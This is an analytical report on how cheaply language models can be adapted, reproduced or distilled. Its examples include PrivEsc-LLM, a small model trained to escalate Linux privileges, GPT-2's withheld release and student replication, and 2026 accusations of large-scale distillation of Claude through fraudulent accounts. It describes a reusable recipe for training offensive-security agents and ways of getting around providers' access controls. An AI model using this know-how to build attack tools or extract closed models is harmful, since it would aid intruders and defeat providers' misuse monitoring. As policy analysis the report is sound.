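The true number must be lower. For the fine-tuning stage, the rule of thumb from the first section gives about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 18% of what the chips could have done in that time.

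Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the pretraining text for the Qwen3 models as about 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 4.04 billion parameters, that implies

6 × 4.04 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Pretraining thus took at least 4,600 times as much computing as everything Normann and colleagues added. At $2.29 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $1.4 million on chips running at 40% of their peak, or $2.6 million at the 22% calculated earlier for the Apple study. Neither figure includes Alibaba's failed experiments, its data, or the later training that taught the model to follow instructions and use tools.

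This explains most of the difference between PrivEsc-LLM and VectraYX-Nano. Their advertised costs differ by a factor of four, but PrivEsc-LLM took more than seven million times as much computation to train. Alibaba paid for nearly all of that computation and released the resulting model for free.

A rule based only on the compute used to adapt a model will miss a run like this. The run used far less than one-third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider.

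### Where the skill stops

In 11 of the 12 scenarios, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in all ten runs. Ten of those scenarios come from families of misconfiguration it was trained on, and the eleventh has no exact counterpart in training. The twelfth involves Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Normann and colleagues deliberately left that whole family of misconfiguration out of training, and the model succeeded in two of ten runs.

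The 93.3% is therefore an average of 100% on 11 scenarios and 20% on one. If half the test scenarios came from families the model had not practised, the average might be nearer 60%. That is only a guess, because the 20% comes from ten runs on a single family, which by the usual statistical formula are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

The March version of the paper reported nine successes out of ten on the same Docker scenario, compared with two in the November version, and presented them as a sign that the skill had transferred. The March model was trained with a different teacher and a more elaborate scoring formula. The success check may also have mattered. In March a root shell or a root login was enough, while the November version uses a marker file owned by root. The November version also describes a failed run in which the model gained control of containers it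 had started itself but never of the target machine, and a looser check might have counted that as a success. Whatever the reason for the drop, a result that changes this much between versions is a poor basis for any firm claim about transfer.

The test is narrow in other ways. Every machine in it has a weakness, so the results don't show whether the model would stop or invent a problem on a properly secured machine. Privilege escalation is also only one part of an intrusion. An attacker must first get in, and afterwards avoid notice and reach something valuable. The model was not trained to do any of these.

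Still, the limit is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer could cover Docker by writing an eleventh generator and training again. For an already documented type of misconfiguration, that takes some programming and perhaps another $121.

### Other cheap adaptations

Other groups have adapted open models to security work for similar amounts, and in most cases the starting model or the choice of test explains much of the result.

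Mulia (2026), in *CyberSecQwen-4B*, describes a version of Qwen3 4B trained further on 14,776 examples using a single AMD chip. The model answers multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence and sorts published vulnerabilities by type. A Hugging Face blog post about the model, also titled *CyberSecQwen-4B*, reports about 7.85 seconds per training step. Ten passes through the data in batches of 16 would take about 9,200 steps, or 20 hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, the run would have cost $40 to $60.

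Mulia compares PrivEsc-LLM 4B with *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, an open-weight model twice its size. Foundation AI, a team at the network equipment company Cisco, built that model on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Multiple choice | Sorting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, before training | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| CyberSecQwen-4B | 58.7% | 66.6% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 50.0% | 68.5% |
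| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | 66.6% | 61.8% |

CyberSecQwen beats the Cisco model on one test and comes within two points on the other. But Gemma 4 E4B, a general-purpose Google model of similar size with no security training, does better on the multiple-choice questions. So does Qwen3 4B before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions, scoring 66.7% when given five worked examples. Some of CyberSecQwen's gain therefore comes from recovering ability that the earlier Qwen model already had, probably including the habit of answering in the required format. Its improvement at sorting vulnerabilities looks more solid. Mulia discloses that the training data for an earlier version of CyberSecQwen overlapped with about 72% of the test, which inflated its scores. He says he removed the overlap before training the released model.

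Even so, CyberSecQwen scored far higher than GhostLM's 81-million-parameter model, which scored 28.9% on what appear to be the same 2,500 questions.

At South Korea's KAIST Cyber Security Research Center, Park, Ko and Cho (2025) trained small models to identify the type of flaw in a piece of C or C++ code. They estimated that training cost $3.52 for CodeBERT on one gaming graphics card and $431 for the larger CodeT5 on four A100s. Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service on the same data would have cost an estimated $9,798 for GPT-3.5 and $30,618 for GPT-4.1. CodeBERT was right 73% of the time and CodeT5 82%, while GPT-4 was right 11% of the time, about the same as guessing among the ten possible answers.

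That comparison favours the small models, which were trained on more than 180,000 labelled examples, while GPT-4 had no training for the task. All the harmless code came from GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line programs, and the flawed code came from other sources, so a model could learn to recognise the style of Coreutils instead of the absence of a flaw. CodeT5 labelled 98% of the harmless samples correctly but only 67–81% of each type of flawed one, as one would expect if it had learned that style. The $3.52 paid for a good score on this collection of code, but the score might be much lower on other code.

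In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) chose a harder and more realistic task, repairing flaws in whole software projects. Training data for this is scarce, so they generated their own. Their system inserts a flaw into a real open-source project and then writes an input that triggers it. It keeps the result only if the project still passes its own tests and the input affects only the altered version. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed. Two teacher models then tried to repair the flaws, and Lbath and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models on the successful repairs.

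The researchers put the cost of this data at $1,032. Creating the flaws used $253 of electricity, and running Gemma 4 as a teacher used another $31. The remaining $748 went almost entirely on fees for GPT-5.4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that served as the second teacher. The total excludes fine-tuning and the two H100s, which the researchers evidently already had. Renting those chips for the recorded hours would cost up to $4,000, but buying the same work by the token would bring the total to $1,237.

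The best student, with 31 billion parameters, repaired 58.0% of 150 real vulnerabilities before training and 72.7% after, almost matching GPT-5.4-mini's 74.0%. Gemma 4 also improved, to 64.7%, when trained only on its own successful repairs, so part of the gain did not depend on a closed model. The 12-billion-parameter version learned from the same teachers and rose from 8.7% to 16.7% at best. Even before this training, the 31-billion-parameter model repaired more than three times as many vulnerabilities as the trained 12-billion-parameter one, so for someone on a small budget, choosing the right free model to start from matters more than the training.

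The 12-billion-parameter model seems to have learned a way of working more than any new knowledge of security. It tested its edits in only 21% of cases before training, and in 83% after training on Gemma's own repairs. When it did test, its success rate hardly changed. Such habits can carry over to new material. All the training projects were in C or C++, yet every student also improved on flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. The 31-billion-parameter model gained only 2.6 points on these flaws, and no student repaired more than 15% of them under the stricter scoring. PrivEsc-LLM's Docker failure looks different, because that model immediately found the relevant feature of the machine but could not complete the task.

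Training on too little data can make a model worse. With 220 examples, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.6%, less than half its score before training. It needed 880 examples to reach 16%.

Fine-tuning costs are similar outside security. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, Platt and Nayak (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about ship movements. The final run took 12 hours on one H100, about $27 at $2.29 an hour, after attempts with two other open models had failed. The model answered 75% of a sample of questions to within 10% of the reference answers. The $27 excludes the cost of generating the questions and answers with GPT-4o and another OpenAI model.

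### Defensive use and misuse

Like Santillana, Normann and colleagues defend their work on privacy grounds, because an agent that inspects a company's servers sees passwords and configuration files. They used only documented misconfigurations, ran everything in isolated containers, and introduced no new attack. Publishing the model and the traces lets other researchers check the results.

These are good reasons, but a model that keeps data from a provider also prevents the provider from seeing how it is used. Anthropic can look for signs of misuse among Claude's customers and close their accounts, but nobody can do this with a model on a private computer. An intruder could also run PrivEsc-LLM against many machines, since each success costs only a fifth of a cent.

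Licences offer little protection here. Mulia lists exploit code and help with attacks as outside CyberSecQwen's intended use, but the model has had no safety training and is released under a permissive open-source licence, so following that restriction is voluntary.

PrivEsc-LLM itself probably adds little to the danger. Its teacher model was already public and better at the task. The methods it applies are also public, and older programs automate some of them, though the March version of the paper reports that those programs succeed only about 25% of the time. Lbath and colleagues have an even stronger defensive case because they trained their models to repair software. They acknowledge that the models' general security skills also improved, but argue that similar abilities already exist elsewhere.

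The recipe is a greater concern than the model. Normann and colleagues expect it to work for other security tasks in which a program can check success, such as reproducing crashes. It needs practice problems and successful examples to imitate, but the model that produces the examples doesn't have to be very capable. In the March version, a weaker open model rarely succeeded unaided but produced usable examples when the researchers gave it the solutions. This works for any technique somebody has already written down, but not for finding unknown flaws in software, where there is no solution to provide. *CyberForge* partly gets around this by using planted flaws, whose locations are known.

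Reinforcement learning alone cannot teach a model a task at which it never succeeds, because it works by strengthening successful attempts. Before any training, Qwen3 4B failed every run on four of the 12 scenarios in the March tests, so it needed the teacher's examples before reinforcement learning could help. For abilities that no open model has and no public document explains, an outsider with $121 would have to get such examples from a closed model or wait until an open model had the ability.

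## GPT-2: a withheld model that graduates rebuilt and anyone can now train for under 100 dollars

PrivEsc-LLM was cheap to train because it was built on a model that Alibaba had released for free. By contrast, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version. Outsiders who wanted it had to wait or train their own, so GPT-2 became the first well-known test of whether withholding a model's weights limits access when other people can afford to reproduce them.

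### Why OpenAI held the model back

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue almost any opening passage in fluent English, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that only about half the samples were reasonable even on topics common in the training text, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training text. It published a paper and a model less than a tenth of the size.

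When OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

The experiment became a "staged release", which OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains as a way to leave time between models for studying risks and benefits. OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected partners the larger versions early to study misuse and detection. Reproduction costs influenced the schedule from the start. OpenAI justified the May release partly on the grounds that many others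 could already train a similar model.

### The students' copy

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided against publishing one, as had the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built a similar model called Grover. Restricting access now depended on every group that could build such a model choosing not to publish it.

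Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings, so they got much of what they needed from a group that had withheld its own largest model. For training text they followed OpenAI's description and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text, and the students tried without success to reach the developers for details. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested.

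They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. That is slightly more than the usual estimate of $43,000 for OpenAI's own run, so the cost of training GPT-2 had not fallen in six months.

The students argued that OpenAI's strategy made sense only if the model was hard to replicate. Since two beginners had managed it, they wrote, "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. They also argued that publishing would help defenders, because the Grover team had found that the best tool for spotting machine-written text was a model that could write it.

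The claim about how many people could rebuild GPT-2 was too strong. Most spammers could not have got $50,000 of computing from Google, and other groups with the means had chosen not to publish. But one release was enough to end OpenAI's control over access. The argument about detection has held up better, and OpenAI gave much the same reason when it released the full model in November.

However, a rebuilt model does not necessarily match the original. Connor Leahy, another student who built his own version in 2019, explained in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's because he lacked details of the original. He had also let training and test data mix, so his early scores were unreliable.

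### What the delay achieved

When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. The students' copy had been public for more than two months by then, so OpenAI's report covers a period when withholding the model had already failed to prevent access. The report is still weak evidence that the model was harmless, because two months is a short time and nobody labels machine-written spam as such. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

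Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be misused when they fine-tuned it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But withholding the full model after the 774-million-parameter version was public gave very little protection. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10, the full model averaged 6.91 and the smaller one averaged 6.72.

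OpenAI used part of the delay to work on defences. Its detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had suggested that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended withholding the model as practice for higher-stakes cases. Both views are compatible with what happened, since OpenAI gained about six months and nobody can tell whether that delay prevented any harm.

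### From $43,000 to $40

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, has since turned retraining GPT-2 into a public contest. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reconstructs the original bill from a Reddit thread and a model page:

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

The chips were Google's TPU v3. OpenAI never published the figure, but it is close to what the students estimated at the time.

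| Date | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | eight H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | eight H100s, 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | eight H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | eight H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | eight H100s, 1.80 hours | $43 |
| June 2026 | eight H100s, 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2024 figure comes from *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (Best of AI, 2024), a summary of Karpathy's earlier attempt. The October 2025 figure comes from the programmer Simon Willison's account of the launch of nanochat, Karpathy's training code. Willison (2025) quotes $24 an hour for the machine. The later times are records from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, except the last, which *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026) gives as the record in June. A frequently quoted price of $20 is for the smallest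 GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (Willison, 2024).

The record run takes 13.2 GPU-hours, which would cost $38 to $58 at Runpod's December prices. Reproducing it would cost about the same, because Karpathy publishes the code, the settings and a script that downloads the data.

"Reaching GPT-2" means beating its score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combined result from 22 tests of language and knowledge. The match is approximate, since Karpathy ran the early March recipe seven times and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with three below GPT-2's. CORE also doesn't measure the ability OpenAI was worried about, which was writing text that fools people. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) compares talking to the resulting model with talking to a kindergartener.

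The training price fell about 590-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. It fell about 2.2-fold a year up to July 2024 and about 4.2-fold a year from then to January 2026. The recent fall was faster partly because people were competing to lower this particular price, so abilities that nobody is racing to reproduce may get cheaper more slowly.

### Where the savings came from

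Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without dividing the savings among them. A rough division is possible.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research which found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows 11-fold over seven years. Comparing rental prices directly gives a smaller gain of roughly sixfold. Google rated the TPU v3 unit it rented out for $8 an hour at 420 trillion operations per second, or 52 trillion per dollar of hourly rent, while an H100 at $3 an hour offers about 330 trillion per dollar. Hardware therefore explains a factor of 6 to 11, leaving a factor of 50 to 95 for everything else.

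The records since 2024 all used the same type of chip, which makes it easier to see what "everything else" contains. Between July 2024 and January 2026, the run shrank from 192 GPU-hours to 24, while the assumed rent fell only from $3.50 to $3 an hour. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from better use of the chips and better training methods. The January run performed 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, or 494 trillion a second per chip, which is half the rated peak, compared with 22% in the Apple study described in the first section.

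For the next six weeks the leaderboard lists what changed at each step:

| Main change | Hours | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise, faster 8-bit arithmetic | 3.04 to 2.91 | 8% |
| More text processed per training step | 2.91 to 2.76 | 10% |
| A different training dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix | 2.76 to 2.02 | 60% |
| Changes found by an automated research program | 2.02 to 1.80 | 22% |

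The shares use a logarithmic scale, so equal percentage savings count equally. They are approximate because Karpathy also adjusted the model's size or the amount of text along the way. Still, a free dataset from a chip company accounted for a larger share than the other three changes together. Karpathy had tried several other datasets, and each had made the results worse.

A parallel contest to train the smallest GPT-2 also shows how much the text matters. According to Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects, contestants cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 45 minutes to 3 minutes on the same eight H100s. The number of training tokens fell nearly as steeply, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so most of the gain came from learning more per token. Many of the individual improvements listed in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* saved only half a second to three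 seconds each.

The last row of the table may matter most for the future, because an AI agent found all of those improvements. It experimented on a smaller model, and the improvements carried over to the larger one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats such contests as a way to measure how much agents speed up AI research. If agents speed it up a lot, a rate of 2.5-fold a year will be a poor guide to the future.

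### What a small budget buys from scratch

Not everyone who trains a model gets these savings. A few volunteers spent $180–260 training NanoColibri from scratch in 2026. They took turns, each training it for a while on one rented GPU and then passing the result on. NanoColibri is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters on any one token, in this case 341 million of 2.7 billion.

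*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, the developers' own write-up, reports that NanoColibri beats two older models trained on similar amounts of text on five of seven tests. On two of those five, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, it scored 22.8% and 22.0%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four answers. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 26.3%, compared with 63% for GPT-2 in OpenAI's original results, although the scoring may have differed.

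So a $200 model from 2026 may well be worse than GPT-2, which others can now match for $40. NanoColibri's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP by the rule of thumb, a quarter of what nanochat's January run took, yet the project used 90 GPU-hours, nearly four times as many. Its chips averaged around 3% of their peak speed. Mixtures of experts are harder to run efficiently, and the volunteers wanted to test a design for laptops, not to set a record. But only people who use the best public recipe can match GPT-2 so cheaply.

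According to the write-up, the model falls short of good small models such as SmolLM2 because it was trained on a thousandth as much text, not because of its design. The developer is looking for grants or a sponsor to fund the next model, which will have 7 billion parameters and need a few thousand H100-hours, at a cost of $9,000–12,000.

Hugo Vergnes reportedly trained a larger, 3.8-billion-parameter model for $998. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, that sum would pay for training on 15 billion tokens at the Apple study's speed and price, or 34 billion at nanochat's speed. That is four to nine tokens per parameter, compared with the Chinchilla optimum of 20.

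*HRM-Text* makes the most impressive claim at this price. It reports that a model with a billion parameters, trained for about $1,500, correctly answers 84.5% of a standard set of school mathematics problems and 60.7% of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model was trained on 40 billion tokens of instructions paired with answers, whereas most models start with raw web text. Larger models often write such pairs. If they did so here, the $1,500 leaves out what others paid to train those larger models.

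### Who gains when training gets cheaper

It is tempting to conclude that falling costs will wear away every large developer's lead. Pilz and colleagues argue that they also push the lead forward. They write the performance of a model, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. A new ability appears first at the company that spends most. It reaches smaller firms later and individuals last, and by then the biggest spender has moved on.

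GPT-2's price history fits both effects. Training a model to match GPT-2 now costs $40, and $43,000 buys about 590 times as much computing as the January run used. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a 15-billion-parameter model, ten times GPT-2's size, on about 290 billion tokens.

The largest spenders have also raised their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates the growth in training, but the rise of about fourfold a year is faster than the fall in the price of training GPT-2. The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' argument holds budgets constant. They also consider growing budgets and conclude that these widen the gap, which this evidence supports.

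Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes both effects at a single company. Magic, which develops coding models, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, for about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and beat every public open base model at predicting text. Magic's recipe is private, so outsiders can't rerun it and the saving doesn't yet widen access. Pilz and colleagues anticipated this too, noting that leading developers increasingly keep their methods to themselves.

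The argument is weakest for tasks that need only a certain level of skill, because once the leader reaches that level, its further progress stops mattering and everyone else catches up. Judging by the Cornell ratings, short, believable news text seems to have been close to that point already in 2019. Privilege escalation looks similar today, since DeepSeek V4 Flash did that task almost as reliably as Claude. Leaders can still use stronger models for defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than protection.

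Dangerous abilities can also first appear in models that cost little to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took only 10^20 FLOP. At the Apple study's speed and price, that much computing costs about $290. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but specialised biological models are an exception that matters for any rule based on computing power.

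The formula does not account for how OpenAI lost control of GPT-2. The access effect took seven years to bring the price of training the model below $100, but students rebuilt it in six months at roughly the original price. They could use published code and computing donated by Google, and they were willing to publish the result. For the restricted models of 2026 too, the cost of a training run may matter less than whether somebody who can already afford one gives the model away.

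### Cheaper to use, or cheaper to train

Arguments about falling costs often rely on figures for the price of using models, not of training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the price per token for a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

Such rates also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites another estimate of about 3-fold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems and 24-fold for an easier set.

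A company that hosts a closed model can charge almost nothing for it and still turn customers away, so a lower price for use does not by itself weaken access controls. The price matters more once a customer has access, because a few hundred dollars then buys a very large number of the model's answers, which can be used as training text.

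## Distillation: training a cheap model on a closed model's outputs

Customers who buy access to a closed model can't see its weights, but they can train another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. PrivEsc-LLM (the student) was distilled from an open model (the teacher), but the method needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with a closed model.

### Why the answers are worth so much

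A closed model's answers contain the results of research that its developer paid for. Teaching a model to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning takes an enormous number of attempts, and each attempt reveals little more than whether it was right. A student model trained on finished solutions gets a correction at every token, and the student's developer doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, quotes a former Alibaba engineer who described the attraction as using the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

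Besides supplying solutions, a teacher model can write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading matters most for tasks where no simple program can check success, such as translating a large codebase into another programming language.

Sources disagree about how good the copy is. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says the transfer involves "minimal performance loss". *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls the transfer a "lossy projection" and argues that a good benchmark score can hide the loss of abilities nobody tested. A student model learns from the teacher only through its answers to the questions somebody asked, so some loss is to be expected.

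### Alpaca and the copying of style

The best-known early case is Stanford's Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a chat model that cost less than $600 to make. The team paid OpenAI under $500 to generate 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers with text-davinci-003, or less than a cent per pair. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the pairs for three hours on eight A100s, for under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

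That near-tie reflects how the answers read more than whether they were right. In one well-written reply, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found the same weakness in imitation models generally. Training on a closed model's answers improved a student's style and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters often did not notice the difference.

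The paper concluded that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a stronger base model than anyone else has, but that if two groups have equally good base models, one can cheaply mimic the other's behaviour. In 2023 the first conclusion mattered more, because LLaMA was far weaker than ChatGPT. Companies have since given away much stronger base models, which makes the second conclusion more important.

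### s1: a reasoning model for 16 dollars

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) showed how much a strong base model changes the result. OpenAI had recently released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but had not published the method. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get a similar effect.

They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples, along with any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the 24,496 that remained they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had made Gemini reason at length. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. This took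 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

16 × 26 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.9 GPU-hours

6.9 × $2.29 ≈ $16

At Runpod's December 2026 prices the same run would cost $20 to $30.

They also used a technique they call budget forcing at the answering stage. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program prevents it from stopping and appends "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
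|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The first two tests are competition mathematics and the third is PhD-level science. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, s1 solved 17, compared with eight for the untrained model and 18 for its teacher. According to the paper's abstract, s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27%. This is a relative figure, and the gap on AIME is 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. On the science questions, s1 was well behind o1-preview.

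A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions correct, but training on them still worked. As in *CyberForge*, the student evidently learned a way of working more than any facts. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes the ability behind this result as latent in the pretrained weights. If so, most of the ability that seems to have been copied from Gemini for $16 came from Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen.

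The $16 also leaves out most of the project. To choose the 1,000 examples, the team had to generate all 59,029 and have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another closed model, grade more than 100,000 attempts by the Qwen models. The model trained on the selected examples scored 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 examples picked at random. One trained on examples picked only for variety scored 26.7%, no better than without the training. Training on the whole collection took 394 GPU-hours, about $900, and gave a score of 53.3%, too close to 50.0% to call an improvement. The team published the data and code, so anyone repeating the work pays only for the short training run.

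Closed models soon became unnecessary for this recipe. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the follow-up, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and Muennighoff and colleagues call s1.1 the better model. DeepSeek also released a 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6% on AIME against R1's 79.8%. That student, s1, and the student that Lbath and colleagues trained to repair software all came close to their teachers without passing them. Imitation seems to bring a student towards its teacher's level, but to go further it needs another source of improvement, such as practice with checked results.

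### How much ability transfers

Results from more recent experiments vary widely with the student model and the test. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Meta model, on reasoning from three commercial models.

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
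| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On school problems, nearly all of the student's gain came from training on written reasoning. The student scored below 1% before training, which suggests that it was failing to present its answers properly, so the gain probably overstates how much mathematics it learned. On the harder problems, training on the best teacher's reasoning raised the student's score five points above what it got from training on answers alone.

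*Beyond Imitation* (2026) used students of four sizes to test a kind of distillation that matches the teacher's probabilities for each word. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The mathematics score did not change at 4 billion parameters and fell by a point at 8 billion. The programming gains also shrank steadily as the students got larger, to 0.6 points for the largest, which is equivalent to one problem.

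This seems to conflict with s1, whose much larger student gained 23 points on AIME before budget forcing. The difference is probably in where the students started. The 4-billion-parameter student already solved 48% of the olympiad problems, so it must have learned to reason at length before the experiment, while the Qwen model used in s1 had not. Distillation appears to help most when the student has knowledge it isn't yet using well. Once a cheap set of examples has fixed that, more examples may add little.

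The political argument is about what a large company could do with millions of answers and its own strong base model, and none of these experiments resembles that.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimated the exchanges came to 150–400 billion tokens. The table divides his estimate among the companies in proportion to their number of exchanges, which assumes the exchanges were equally long.

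| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122–325 billion |

CNAS argues that this amount, even split three ways, would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude, and the split was far from equal. DeepSeek's share was less than 60% the size of R1's fine-tuning data. The argument is much stronger for MiniMax, whose share was larger.

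Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written in 2025. At those list prices, collecting all of this data would have cost between $450,000 and $6 million, which is too much for a student project but very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation, some of whom pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

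In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The objection is fair, but the figure covers only a training run, so it would understate the cost of the project even if DeepSeek had never queried an American model.

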